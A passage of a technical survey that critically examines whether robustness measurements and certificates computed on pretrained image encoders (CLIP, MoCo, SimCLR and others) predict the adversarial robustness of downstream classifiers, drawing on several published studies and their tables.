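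In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) give an example of a scale-free measure that works within one encoder but fails between encoders. They attacked six encoders trained to match pictures with text: ordinary CLIP, four adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, and a related model, SigLIP. Each attack raised the cosine similarity between an image and the description of a target class. A ResNet-50 classifier that played no part in the attack then measured how much evidence of the target the image contained.

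Within each robust encoder, images whose similarity rose more also tended to contain more evidence of the target, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. Within ordinary CLIP, the correlation was about zero. Yang and Zhou found no consistent relationship across the six encoders. In their first experiment, with three encoders, the order was reversed, with ordinary CLIP reaching the highest similarity while its attacked images contained the least evidence. These comparisons use evidence of the target rather than the robustness of a downstream classifier, so they don't directly refute the label-free measures. But they show that cancelling the scale doesn't by itself make a number comparable between encoders.

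### The check against classifiers

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also examined whether encoders that score better on their measures give more robust classifiers. They fine-tuned MOCOv2 for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on attacked images, again without labels. They trained one version against targeted attacks on the embedding, one against untargeted attacks, and one against attacks that raised MOCOv2's training loss. They then trained linear heads on the frozen encoders.

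For the impersonation test, they used pictures of cats and dogs that the classifier had labeled correctly. Using only the encoder, they attacked each cat picture to imitate a dog and each dog picture to imitate a cat, and recorded how often this fooled the classifier. They repeated the whole procedure with MOCOv3, a transformer encoder.

| Encoder | Overlap risk | Breakaway risk | Fooled, 3 steps | Fooled, 10 steps | Fooled, 50 steps |
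|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOv2 | 91.8% | 0.254% | 34.2% | 62.8% | 76.4% |
| – targeted | 0.0% | 0.049% | 18.9% | 60.1% | 76.2% |
| – untargeted | 0.0% | 0.001% | 15.7% | 56.3% | 71.8% |
| – training loss | 0.0% | 0.000% | 15.2% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 62.8% | 0.230% | 21.0% | 52.4% | 90.2% |
| – targeted | 9.6% | 0.406% | 38.3% | 77.5% | 95.6% |
| – untargeted | 5.7% | 0.401% | 29.7% | 75.1% | 95.4% |
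| – training loss | 4.4% | 0.285% | 22.7% | 76.0% | 95.4% |

For MOCOv2, every label-free measure improved. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, for example, rose from zero to between 17% and 64%. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write that even the worst of the three versions beats the best ordinary encoder on every measure. This holds except for breakaway risk, which is lower for SimCLR (0.039%) than for the version trained against targeted attacks (0.049%).

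The classifiers also improved against weak attacks. A three-step attack fooled the classifier on 34% of the pictures with the original encoder and on 15% to 19% with the fine-tuned ones. After 50 steps the difference had almost disappeared, so an attacker could still fool the classifier on more than 70% of the pictures even when the overlap risk was zero.

Step size may explain much of this mismatch. The paper's example images of impersonation come from an attack with steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.10. If the rates in the table come from the same attack, three of its steps could change a pixel by 0.03, three times as much as the ten smaller steps used to compute the overlap risk.

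Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the successful 50-step attacks on the fine-tuned MOCOv2 encoders left visible distortions, some resembling the target animal, which a person checking the images might notice. Yang and Zhou's experiments are consistent with this. At budgets of 16/255 and 64/255, their independent classifier detected more evidence of the target in images attacked through robust encoders than in those attacked through ordinary CLIP. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the attack easier to see even where the attack still succeeded.

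A second test used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. With high probability, this gives a radius within which no perturbation changes the answer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right with a radius of at least a given size. At an L2 radius of 0.935, certified accuracy was three times as high after the fine-tuning as before.

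That result is encouraging, but 0.935 is close to the largest radius the method can certify. With the noise level used and 100,000 copies per image, the limit is about 0.95, even if every copy gets the same answer. Few of the 200 test images are likely to reach 0.935, so a threefold increase could be only a few percentage points. The fine-tuned encoders also did better at smaller radii, but by less.

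The results for MOCOv3 show the danger of relying on any one measure. Fine-tuning cut its overlap risk from 63% to between 4% and 10% and raised its median margin from −3% to between 18% and 27%, yet the classifiers became easier to fool at every number of steps. Breakaway risk got worse, which this time was consistent with the classifiers becoming easier to fool. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low, which might explain why the training worked poorly but not why the overlap risk improved so much. The two tests of the classifiers also gave conflicting results, since certified accuracy rose at almost every radius.

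### Why this does not yet test a forecast

The check compares each encoder with fine-tuned versions of itself. It can show that a training method makes an encoder more stable and its classifiers more robust, but not that a user could measure two unrelated encoders and pick the one that will give the more robust classifier. For MOCOv2, all the label-free measures improved together, so the experiment also can't show which of them, if any, predicts robustness. Two of the three versions were also trained against the same kinds of attack that the measures use, which could improve the measurements more than the robustness.

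Petrov and Kwiatkowska publish impersonation rates for all seven ordinary encoders but don't compare them with the label-free measures. A separate calculation from their figures gives a rank correlation of 0.54 between the overlap risk and the share of pictures fooled, both after 3 steps and after 10. After 50 steps the correlation is −0.32, so encoders with less overlap tended to be slightly easier to fool. With seven encoders, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be unlikely by chance, so neither figure is strong evidence for or against the measure.

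Choosing an encoder by its relative quantile could go badly wrong. After 50 steps, AMDIM had the highest relative quantile of the seven encoders and MOCOv2 the lowest, so AMDIM looked the hardest to steer towards a target. But the attack fooled AMDIM's classifier on 91.0% of the pictures, the highest rate, and MOCOv2's on 76.4%, the lowest. One possible reason is that an attack only has to cross the classifier's boundary, not reach the target. AMDIM's typical embedding was already more than halfway to the target, with 44% of the distance left, so the extra progress against MOCOv2 may have made no difference to the prediction.

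The impersonation test is also narrow. It covers a single pair of animals, and it should favour the relative quantile and the overlap risk because it uses the same targeted attack as they do. The pictures differ slightly between encoders because each classifier was attacked only on pictures it had classified correctly. A different test of robustness could also rank a different encoder first. AMDIM, for example, is the best of the seven by average certified radius under randomised smoothing. Petrov and Kwiatkowska list finding better predictors of downstream robustness as an open problem.

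## Can downstream robustness be certified from the encoder alone?

The label-free measures described so far all depend on attacks, which can miss the worst perturbation. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size, the certified radius, can break a stated property. For a classifier, the property is that the predicted class stays the same, but before the classifier exists, the property has to concern the embeddings.

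### Staying closer to the original image

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, chose a property based on similarity. Their method, RVCL, is meant for contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar images similar embeddings and push the others apart. Take an image x⁺ and a different image x⁻. The encoder passes at an L∞ budget ε if every perturbed version x′ of x⁺ stays more similar to x⁺ than to x⁻:

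cos( g(x′), g(x⁺) ) > cos( g(x′), g(x⁻) )

The largest budget at which this holds is the encoder's robust radius for the pair. Both cosines divide by the length of g(x′), so that length cancels and the comparison becomes

w · g(x′) > 0, where w = g(x⁺)/‖g(x⁺)‖₂ − g(x⁻)/‖g(x⁻)‖₂

The vector w depends only on the two clean images, so it acts as a fixed linear layer with one output. Tools for verifying ordinary classifiers can therefore verify the encoder plus this layer without labels.

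For the two-pixel encoder, let x⁺ be (0.1, 0.6) and x⁻ be (1, 0). Their embeddings are (0.8, 0.6) and (2, 0). Dividing each by its length gives (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), and the difference between these is w = (−0.2, 0.6). The output is 0.4 · (x₂ − x₁), which is 0.2 for the clean image. An attacker can lower it by at most 0.8ε, so the robust radius is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

Finding the lowest output exactly is an NP-complete problem for a real network, so Wang and Liu mostly use CROWN, a verifier that computes a lower bound. Their networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. CROWN encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. If a unit's input can range from −1 to 1, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. The lines make the calculation fast, but they allow outputs that the network cannot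 produce, and the bound gets looser with each layer. A lower bound above zero proves that the encoder passes, but an encoder whose bound is below zero may pass or fail.

A binary search then finds the certified radius. It tries the midpoint between 0 and 1, moves up if the proof succeeds and down if it fails, and repeats until the remaining interval is shorter than one millionth. The encoder's score is the average certified radius over many images, each paired with several others.

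### What the encoder's radius implies for a classifier

Wang and Liu's main theorem is about a linear head trained on the embeddings of x⁺ and the images it is compared with. They prove that the encoder's robust radius for each pair is at least as large as the radius within which the head keeps its prediction for x⁺. They conclude that a larger encoder radius means a more robust classifier.

That conclusion doesn't follow from an upper bound. If the theorem holds, a large encoder radius is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient. The encoder's radius in the example above is 0.25, but if the head sorts images by whether the second pixel is above 0.55, an attacker can change the head's answer for x⁺ by lowering that pixel from 0.6 by slightly more than 0.05.

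Using the certified radius weakens the link further. The encoder's true radius is at least as large as both its certified radius and, by the theorem, the classifier's radius, so the classifier's radius can be larger or smaller than the certified one. Showing that no classifier on the encoder can be robust beyond some radius would require an upper limit on the encoder's true radius, which comes from a successful attack rather than a verifier.

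The proof also doesn't rule out exceptions to the theorem. It uses extreme value theory, which describes the largest and smallest values in large samples, and assumes that the distances from x⁺ to the other images are independent draws whose minimum converges to a known type of distribution. From this it derives two probabilities that a nearby embedding belongs with x⁺, one for the pair and one for the head, and shows that the pair's is at least as high. It then converts both into radii with a lemma that gives only a lower limit for each radius, so a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger radius.

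The two-pixel encoder is a counterexample. The head that separates its two embeddings by the widest margin has its boundary halfway between (0.8, 0.6) and (2, 0). An attacker needs a budget of 0.3 to push x⁺ across that boundary, which is more than the encoder's radius of 0.25. This reverses the expected order because cosine similarity ignores the greater length of the second embedding. The proof assumes large samples rather than a single pair, but a certificate for an individual image would have to hold here too, so the theorem is better read as a statement about typical cases.

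### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and Liu trained small encoders with increasingly strong adversarial training, then trained linear heads on clean images. They scored each encoder on 100 test images, comparing each image with 10 others. On both datasets, the encoder's score, the classifier's average certified radius and its accuracy under PGD attack all rose with the strength of the adversarial training.

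The score therefore ranked the encoders correctly without labels, but this was an easy test. The encoders in each series had the same architecture and differed only in how strongly they were trained. Their training also used the same kind of similarity attack that the score measures robustness against. Each head used the dataset its encoder had learned from, so the experiment did not test transfer to a new task.

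The score poorly predicted the size of the classifier's radius. On CIFAR-10, the encoder's average certified radius was about ten times the classifier's. For one encoder, about 90% of 500 images had certified radii between 0.044 and 0.093, or roughly 11/255 to 24/255. These exceed the usual budget of 8/255, but radii a tenth that size would be only 1/255 to 2/255. Wang and Liu point out that making an image resemble another particular image is harder than changing its label.

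Another test measured how much the verifiers miss, using a heavily attacked copy of x⁺ as x⁻ to make the pairs difficult. The table compares CROWN with β-CROWN, a slower verifier with tighter bounds.

| Encoder | Budget | Pairs that withstood PGD | Proved by β-CROWN | Proved by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training at 0.3 | 0.3 | 100% | 98% | 42% |
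| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8.8/255 | 6/255 | 100% | 24% | 11% |

In the last row, the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. A low certified score may therefore reflect a loose verifier as much as a fragile encoder, which complicates comparisons between encoders of different designs.

### Limiting how far an embedding can move

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) only needs to run the encoder, not analyse it layer by layer, so it works with any architecture. However, it certifies a modified version of the encoder. To embed an image, the modified encoder adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the original encoder on each, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting embeddings. A few stray embeddings barely affect this centre, though they could shift an average a long way.

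Suppose that, for every perturbed image x′ within the budget, the ball of radius R around the centre for x contains more than half of the noisy embeddings of x′. The smallest ball for x′ contains at least half of the same embeddings, so the two balls share a point. The smallest ball's radius is at most R, so the two centres are at most 2R apart.

Nobody can check every x′, but the noise makes this unnecessary. If a ball contains a share p of the noisy embeddings of x, then for any x′ at an L2 distance of at most ε it contains at least

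Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

of the noisy embeddings of x′, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For ε = σ, a ball that contains just over 84% of the embeddings of x will contain more than half of those of any x′. In practice, Kumar and Goldstein replace the exact centre with the sampled embedding that has the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the limit from 2R to 3R. They also require slightly more than 84% to allow for sampling error, and the result holds with 99% confidence.

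Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied the method to MOCOv2 and its three adversarially fine-tuned versions, using 200 images and σ = 0.25. They expressed the certified radii as percentiles of the distances between clean embeddings. The fine-tuned versions had smaller radii, which means their embeddings were more stable. This usefully supports their attack-based results, because gradient masking cannot affect a certificate.

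The fine-tuned versions of MOCOv3 also had better certificates, even though impersonation attacks fooled their classifiers more often than before. These results are compatible because the certificates apply to the smoothed encoder, whereas the attacks targeted the ordinary one with far larger perturbations. With that noise level and 100,000 samples per certificate, the method can certify robustness only to perturbations with an L2 length of up to about 0.6. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows an L2 length of about 19.

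A certified limit on how far the representation can move can replace the PGD estimate in the margin condition. Checking the condition still requires a trained head, and the classifier must use the smoothed encoder, which takes thousands of encoder runs per image.

### Dividing the proof between encoder and head

Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, divide the robustness proof between a company that hosts an encoder and a client who trains a classifier head on its embeddings. The encoder's weights are private, so the client can't verify the encoder and head together. The client instead calculates how far an embedding can move before the head's prediction might change. For a linear head, this distance is the normalised margin. The client sends the image and the distance to the service, which returns a perturbation size within which the embedding provably moves less than that distance.

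The service finds this size by binary search. For each candidate size, CROWN gives limits L_i and U_i on how far the i-th number in the embedding can fall or rise, and the service combines them:

limit on movement = √( Σ_i max(L_i², U_i²) )

The limit is somewhat loose, because a single perturbation usually can't push every number to its extreme at once. For the two-pixel encoder, a perturbation of L2 length r can change the two numbers by up to 2.24r and r, so the combined limit is 2.45r, while the largest possible movement is 2.29r. For the earlier head with a normalised margin of 0.2, the service would return a radius of 0.082, but the true safe radius is 0.2 because that head depends only on the second pixel.

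Before any task is known, the provider can use this method to calculate a proven limit on how far each unlabelled image's embedding can move at every perturbation size. Only the distance that the head can tolerate must be calculated after the task is known.

Splitting the proof reduced the certified radius only slightly in the experiments. Qu and colleagues pretrained an encoder on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and built classifiers with two hidden layers for other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.138 through the service and 0.157 when CROWN could analyse the whole classifier. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the corresponding radii were 0.258 and 0.286.

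The pretraining method mattered much more. The table gives the average certified L2 radius for three encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet without labels. RoCL adds adversarial training. Qu and colleagues' method penalises the product of the layers' spectral norms, which limits how much the encoder can amplify any perturbation.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
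| RoCL | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| MoCo with the spectral-norm penalty | 0.138 | 0.258 | 0.090 |

The encoders rank in the same order on all three tasks, which is good evidence that provable stability in a frozen encoder carries over to different classifiers. It is weaker evidence about robustness to actual attacks, because Qu and colleagues compare certified radii here, not accuracy under attack. CROWN's bounds may be looser for the adversarially trained encoder, while the penalty directly reduces the stretching that such bounds have to allow for, so the order of the encoders' actual robustness could be different.

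Even the best certified radii are small. An L2 radius of 0.138 on a 32 by 32 colour image guarantees robustness only to L∞ perturbations of up to about 0.6/255, which is less than the smallest change in pixel value an 8-bit image can store.

### A bound that needs no trained head

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove a bound on downstream loss that can be stated before anyone trains a head. They assume that every image belongs to a hidden class and that pretraining uses triples: an image x, a second image from the same class, and a third from a randomly drawn class. The loss on a triple is low if the embedding of x has a larger dot product with the second embedding than with the third. An attacker perturbs x to raise this loss. For tasks with two classes, the bound is

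average adversarial loss over tasks ≤ ( L_adv − τ · ℓ(0) ) / (1 − τ) + sampling term

Here L_adv is the average loss on attacked triples, τ is the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and ℓ(0) is the loss when two scores are tied. The subtraction accounts for triples whose three images all share a class, because no encoder can do better than a tie on these on average.

The proof uses a simple linear head whose weights for each class are that class's mean embedding. For an attacked image, the difference between two classes' scores is the dot product of the image's embedding with the difference between the two class means. A triple replaces each mean with a single example. Because the loss is convex, its average over examples is at least as large as the loss computed from the means. The best linear head does at least as well as this one, so the bound also holds for it.

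Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so τ = 0.1, and the loss is logistic with base-2 logarithms, so ℓ(0) = 1. If L_adv is 0.4, the bound is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.33, ignoring the sampling term. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so an attacker can cause errors on at most a third of the images, on average over the 45 pairs of classes.

But the average would also be 0.33 if one pair had a loss of 15 and the other 44 had none. An encoder might separate nearly all animals robustly but confuse wolves with huskies under attack. The bound would still look good, and someone building a classifier for wolves and huskies would have no warning. The bound also covers only tasks made from the pretraining classes, drawn with the same frequencies, so it doesn't apply to new kinds of images.

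The bound is also hard to calculate for a real encoder. L_adv requires the worst perturbation of every triple, which PGD may not find, so a PGD estimate can make the bound too low. The sampling term grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, which can be very large in a deep network. The theorem also assumes that similar pairs are independent draws from the same class, but unlabelled data doesn't show which images share a class. Contrastive methods such as MoCo usually make each pair by altering one image in two ways, so the two images aren't independent.

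Zou and Liu's experiments test training ideas suggested by the theory but don't test how tight the bound is. For example, penalizing the weights of a three-layer network raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD attack from 67.7% to 69.3% at a budget of 0.01.

### The cost, and what has changed since 2025

In this line of work, verifiers such as CROWN have so far certified only very small encoders. The largest in Wang and Liu's experiments has about 0.9 million weights, compared with about 66 million in Nern and colleagues' ImageNet network. According to Qu and colleagues, the computation required grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size, so doubling both multiplies it by 32.

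Smoothing methods can handle much larger encoders. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies three encoders from image-text models, including CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has about 300 million weights. It computes a lower bound on the similarity between an image's clean and attacked embeddings, and reports the share of images for which this bound stays above 0.5. To improve the certificates, it trains an extra module for each encoder, also without labels.

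| Method | Encoder | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| RVCL, with five comparison images | 0.9 million weights, CIFAR-10 | 3.7 seconds with CROWN, 922 with β-CROWN |
| REaaS | 0.55 million weights, images of 32 by 32 pixels | About 1 second for the service |
| Center smoothing, as Petrov and Kwiatkowska used it | ResNet-50, about 24 million weights | 110,000 noisy copies |
| *Feature-Space Smoothing* | CLIP ViT-L/14, about 300 million weights | 10,000 noisy copies |

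The size of the encoder is therefore no longer the main obstacle to certifying an embedding, if the user accepts a smoothed encoder, a small chance of error and thousands of runs. Certifying a prediction still requires a task. *Feature-Space Smoothing* evaluates predictions separately, on ImageNet classification and on matching pictures with captions.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) also certifies predictions, but mainly against attackers who tamper with the examples used to adapt a model. One version also smooths the encoder, so a small change to an example can move its embedding only a limited distance. The certificate applies to the predicted class after adaptation, so a user can't obtain it while still choosing an encoder.

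## Do measurements taken before transfer put encoders in the right order?

Someone choosing among encoders does not need a certificate if a measurement ranks them correctly. The tests described so far were too small to settle whether any measurement does. Nern and colleagues compared two encoders on new tasks, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska compared seven, with conflicting results. Later studies have tried other measurements, some on more encoders and some on thousands of images.

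### Attacking the encoder on its original task

Çağatan and colleagues compared eight encoders with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and the same pretraining images (ImageNet). They first attacked each encoder's ImageNet classifier. Then they froze the encoder, trained linear heads on other datasets, including datasets of aircraft, cars, flowers and food, and attacked the resulting classifiers. Finally, they repeated the tests on these other datasets with full fine-tuning.

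Their predictor is an attack on the original task that uses labels, and it requires an ImageNet head for every encoder. For Barlow Twins and VICReg, only the encoder was public, so they had to train the heads themselves. The measurement still comes before any work on the downstream task.

They used instance attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each image, and universal attacks, which compute a single perturbation meant to work across the whole dataset. The table averages over all the attacks, and its last two columns also average over the downstream datasets.

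| Encoder | Accuracy lost on ImageNet | Robust accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy lost after linear probing | Robust accuracy after linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 46% | 40.5% | 51% | 40.3% |
| BYOL | 48% | 38.9% | 55% | 36.6% |
| VICReg | 48% | 37.0% | 54% | 37.7% |
| Barlow Twins | 49% | 36.5% | 54% | 37.8% |
| SimCLR | 53% | 32.1% | 57% | 33.0% |
| DINO | 55% | 34.2% | 57% | 35.6% |
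| ResNet50, trained with labels | 55% | 34.5% | 60% | 31.2% |
| SwAV | 57% | 32.6% | 60% | 32.4% |

"Accuracy lost" is the share of clean accuracy that the attacks remove. The next table shows how well the accuracy lost on ImageNet predicted the accuracy lost after transfer. The Spearman correlation measures how closely the two rankings match, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the values lie to a straight line.

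| Attacks | Adaptation | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Linear probing | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Instance | Linear probing | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Universal | Linear probing | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Instance | Full fine-tuning | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Universal | Full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.93 |

With eight encoders, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and all three results for linear probing do. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that attacking an encoder on ImageNet can effectively predict how robust it will be after linear probing. This is the best published evidence that a measurement taken before transfer can rank encoders, but it has important limits.

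The correlations concern the share of accuracy lost, while a user usually cares about the accuracy that remains. I calculated the rank correlation between robust accuracy on ImageNet and robust accuracy after linear probing separately from the first table, and it is 0.74, which only just reaches the threshold. The encoder trained with labels ranks fifth on ImageNet but last after transfer. Clean accuracy on ImageNet would be a worse guide, since its rank correlation with robust accuracy after transfer is about −0.5.

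Averaging over many datasets and attacks also makes the forecast look better than it would for a single task. Çağatan and colleagues report results for a single-step attack separately, and from those figures the rank correlation between accuracy lost on ImageNet and accuracy lost after linear probing is only about 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. Of the eight encoders, the one trained with labels loses the smallest share of its accuracy on both datasets, although it ties for the largest share in the overall average.

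The attacks were probably mild, too. None of the eight encoders had adversarial training, yet they averaged between 31% and 40% robust accuracy. In *Robust CLIP*, attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced ordinary CLIP to 0.0% on nearly every dataset. A strong attack might well do the same to all eight encoders, leaving no order to predict.

The encoder itself needs to be measured, because which pretraining method is more robust can depend on the architecture. With ResNets, MoCoV3 loses 46% of its ImageNet accuracy and DINO loses 55%. With ViT-B, the larger transformer tested, MoCoV3 loses 51% and DINO loses 42%.

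### Why the head still matters

Çağatan and colleagues also measured how strongly each head responds when the embedding moves. For the single-step attack, they divided the average distance the class scores moved by the average distance the embedding moved. On ImageNet, this ratio was 3.0 for the encoder trained with labels and 17.4 for SwAV. The same movement of the embedding changes SwAV's scores almost six times as much, so ranking the two encoders by raw embedding distance could be badly misleading.

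Çağatan and colleagues computed a second ratio that removes the effect of scale but still depends on the head. It uses only angles, dividing the change in the direction of the scores by the change in the direction of the embedding. Under linear probing, this ratio explained between 56% and 85% of the differences in how much accuracy the encoders lost, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. Since the ratio can't be computed without a head, a measurement of the encoder alone may miss much of what separates these encoders. Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack could give different results.

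Full fine-tuning changes the order much more. Under instance attacks, the rank correlation with ImageNet falls to 0.12, which is too weak to be useful. The clearest case is SwAV, which on CIFAR-10 under the single-step attack loses the most accuracy of the eight encoders after linear probing (79%) but the least after fine-tuning (17%). Across all eight, the rank correlation between the two sets of losses is about −0.8, so the order almost reverses.

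Encoders stay in much the same order of vulnerability to universal attacks after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that these attacks exploit weaknesses that the architecture and pretraining method build deeply into the network. They may be right, but an attacker who can compute a perturbation for each image is usually more dangerous, and the ImageNet ranking is of little use for predicting which encoders will resist that attacker after fine-tuning.

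Robustness on ImageNet also fails to predict robustness on other types of task. In segmentation, all eight encoders lose between 73% and 78% of their performance under attack, and Çağatan and colleagues found no strong correlation between these losses and those on ImageNet. With its weights frozen, VICReg loses 84% of its performance at detecting people in photographs, more than any other encoder except SimCLR, even though it is one of the least vulnerable on ImageNet.

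### The spread of embeddings under ordinary edits

The measure in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* needs no labels. It uses nine ordinary edits, such as JPEG compression, blur, noise and changes of brightness, each at several strengths. The measure, called DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of an image and all its edited versions:

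DivergenceRadius = min over c of max over k of ‖g(x_k) − c‖₂

Here x_k is the k-th version of the image and c is the centre of the ball. All embeddings are first scaled to length 1, so the encoder's output scale has no effect and the radius is between 0 and 1.

Suppose three versions of an image have embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1. The smallest ball containing them also has radius 1, so DivergenceRadius is 1, its worst possible value. A measure based on the two most distant embeddings would not reach its worst value, because no two are directly opposite each other. In practice, the radius levels off with about five evenly spaced strengths per edit, so the measurement takes only a few runs of the encoder per image.

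The study measures six encoders, four from the CLIP family and two from DINOv2. The CLIP transformers have smaller radii than CLIP ResNets of similar size under every edit. Other comparisons depend on the edit. Under JPEG compression, for example, the average radius on ImageNet pictures is 0.038 for DINOv2 ViT-L/14 and 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14. Under defocus blur the order reverses, with 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP.

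It is unclear whether these differences predict which encoder will give the better classifier. The study tests classification with only two of the six encoders, and their heads differ. CLIP ViT-L/14 compares images with the class names (zero-shot classification), while DINOv2 ViT-g/14 uses a linear head. The evidence for prediction therefore comes from comparing edits and images within one encoder.

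Within each encoder, the average radius correlates strongly with the accuracy lost across the nine edits, with Pearson correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 on both ImageNet and Food101, a collection of food photographs. For individual images, the study fits a straight line from the radius to accuracy on the edited versions, using half of the test images, and reports low mean squared errors when predicting the other half.

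Those errors are hard to judge without knowing the error of a constant guess. Suppose a classifier gets every version of 85% of the images right and every version of the rest wrong. Guessing 85% for every image would then give a mean squared error of only 0.13, without distinguishing one image from another.

Ordinary edits are also far milder than attacks. The most harmful edit lowers CLIP ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%. In *Robust CLIP*, an attack with a budget of 2/255 lowers accuracy to 0.0% for the same type of encoder. An encoder can be fairly stable under blur and compression and still have no robustness to attacks. The study of ordinary edits leaves adversarial perturbations to future work.

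### Testing encoders on synthetic noise

*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measurement that uses synthetic classes instead of real images. *What Would Gauss Say About Representations?* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to ten encoders. Both use classes for which the best possible classifier is known from theory, and measure how much of the separation between the classes survives in the embedding.

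The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a difficulty s between 0.1 and 5, and generate two classes of images that consist of Gaussian noise. On average, the pixels are slightly brighter in one class than in the other.
2. Run the encoder on these images and fit a Gaussian distribution to the embeddings of each class, with the same covariance for both.
3. Derive the best linear classifier for the fitted distributions, apply it to new noise images, and record its accuracy and the average margin of the correctly classified images.
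4. Repeat this for 50 values of s, and compare the results with the best possible results on the noise images themselves.

For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the average value of a pixel differs between the classes by only about 0.03 even in the easiest task, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up all the pixels can still separate the classes almost perfectly.

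The margin in step 3 is an image's distance from the classifier's boundary divided by the distance from the centre of its class to the boundary. On the noise images themselves, the average margin of the correctly classified images depends only on the accuracy a:

reference margin = 1 + exp(−z²/2) / ( √(2π) · a · z ), where z = Φ⁻¹(a)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. At 90% accuracy, z is 1.28, the exponential is 0.44 and the denominator is 2.89, so the reference margin is about 1.15. This average is above 1 because it leaves out the images on the wrong side of the boundary. At 70% accuracy, it leaves out more images, and the reference margin is 1.95.

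Ko and colleagues interpret this curve as a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since the margin falls as accuracy rises. But the margin falls because it is divided by the distance to the class centre. Without this division, the average distance from the boundary rises from 1.02 at 70% accuracy to 1.48 at 90%, so the easier task has both higher accuracy and more room for perturbations.

To turn these results into a score, SynBench sets an accuracy threshold and averages the margins over all 50 difficulties, counting the margin as zero at any difficulty where the accuracy doesn't exceed the threshold. It repeats this for every threshold from 70% to 100%, which gives a curve. The score is the area under the encoder's curve divided by the area under the reference curve. A score of 1 would mean the encoder preserves the separation between the classes as well as the reference does.

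### What the SynBench score tracks

The calculation measures margins between embeddings without attacking the encoder's input. It therefore can't detect an encoder that keeps two classes far apart but lets a tiny change in the image move its embedding across the gap. Ko and colleagues' own tests on the noise images show how much this matters. They trained linear heads and attacked the classifiers using PGD with an L2 budget of 0.2.

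| Encoder | SynBench score | Clean accuracy on noise images | Robust accuracy on noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 0.66 | 99.8% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 0.60 | 99.4% | 51.6% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 0.55 | 99.3% | 50.4% |
| ViT-B/8, DINO | 0.50 | 98.8% | 49.6% |
| ViT-S/16, DINO | 0.48 | 97.9% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S/8, DINO | 0.40 | 95.8% | 51.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.33 | 96.4% | 52.9% |
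| ViT-L/16 | 0.26 | 96.1% | 52.9% |
| ViT-B/16, before fine-tuning on ImageNet | 0.20 | 92.1% | 51.3% |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 0.01 | 76.0% | 50.8% |

Calculated from these figures, the score's rank correlation is 0.96 with clean accuracy and −0.34 with robust accuracy. The negative correlation could easily be chance, because every encoder's robust accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the encoder with the highest score is no more robust to this attack than the one with the lowest. The score ranks encoders by how well they preserve the classes, not by how robust they are.

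This also helps explain the score's agreement with linear probing on real tasks. The 2024 version compares the score with average clean accuracy on 27 tasks, including flowers, satellite images and traffic signs. The Pearson correlation is 0.79 with 2,048 synthetic images per difficulty level, 0.89 with 8,192 and 0.92 with 32,768. Each correlation uses only five encoders, and Ko and colleagues calculate a 90% confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.99 for the highest one. When they added four more encoders, the correlation was 0.88, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.97.

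The margins may add little to the forecast when there are many synthetic noise images. With 32,768 of them, the loss of a classifier trained on their embeddings gives a correlation of −0.92, which is just as strong (a lower loss is better). SynBench has an advantage with fewer images.

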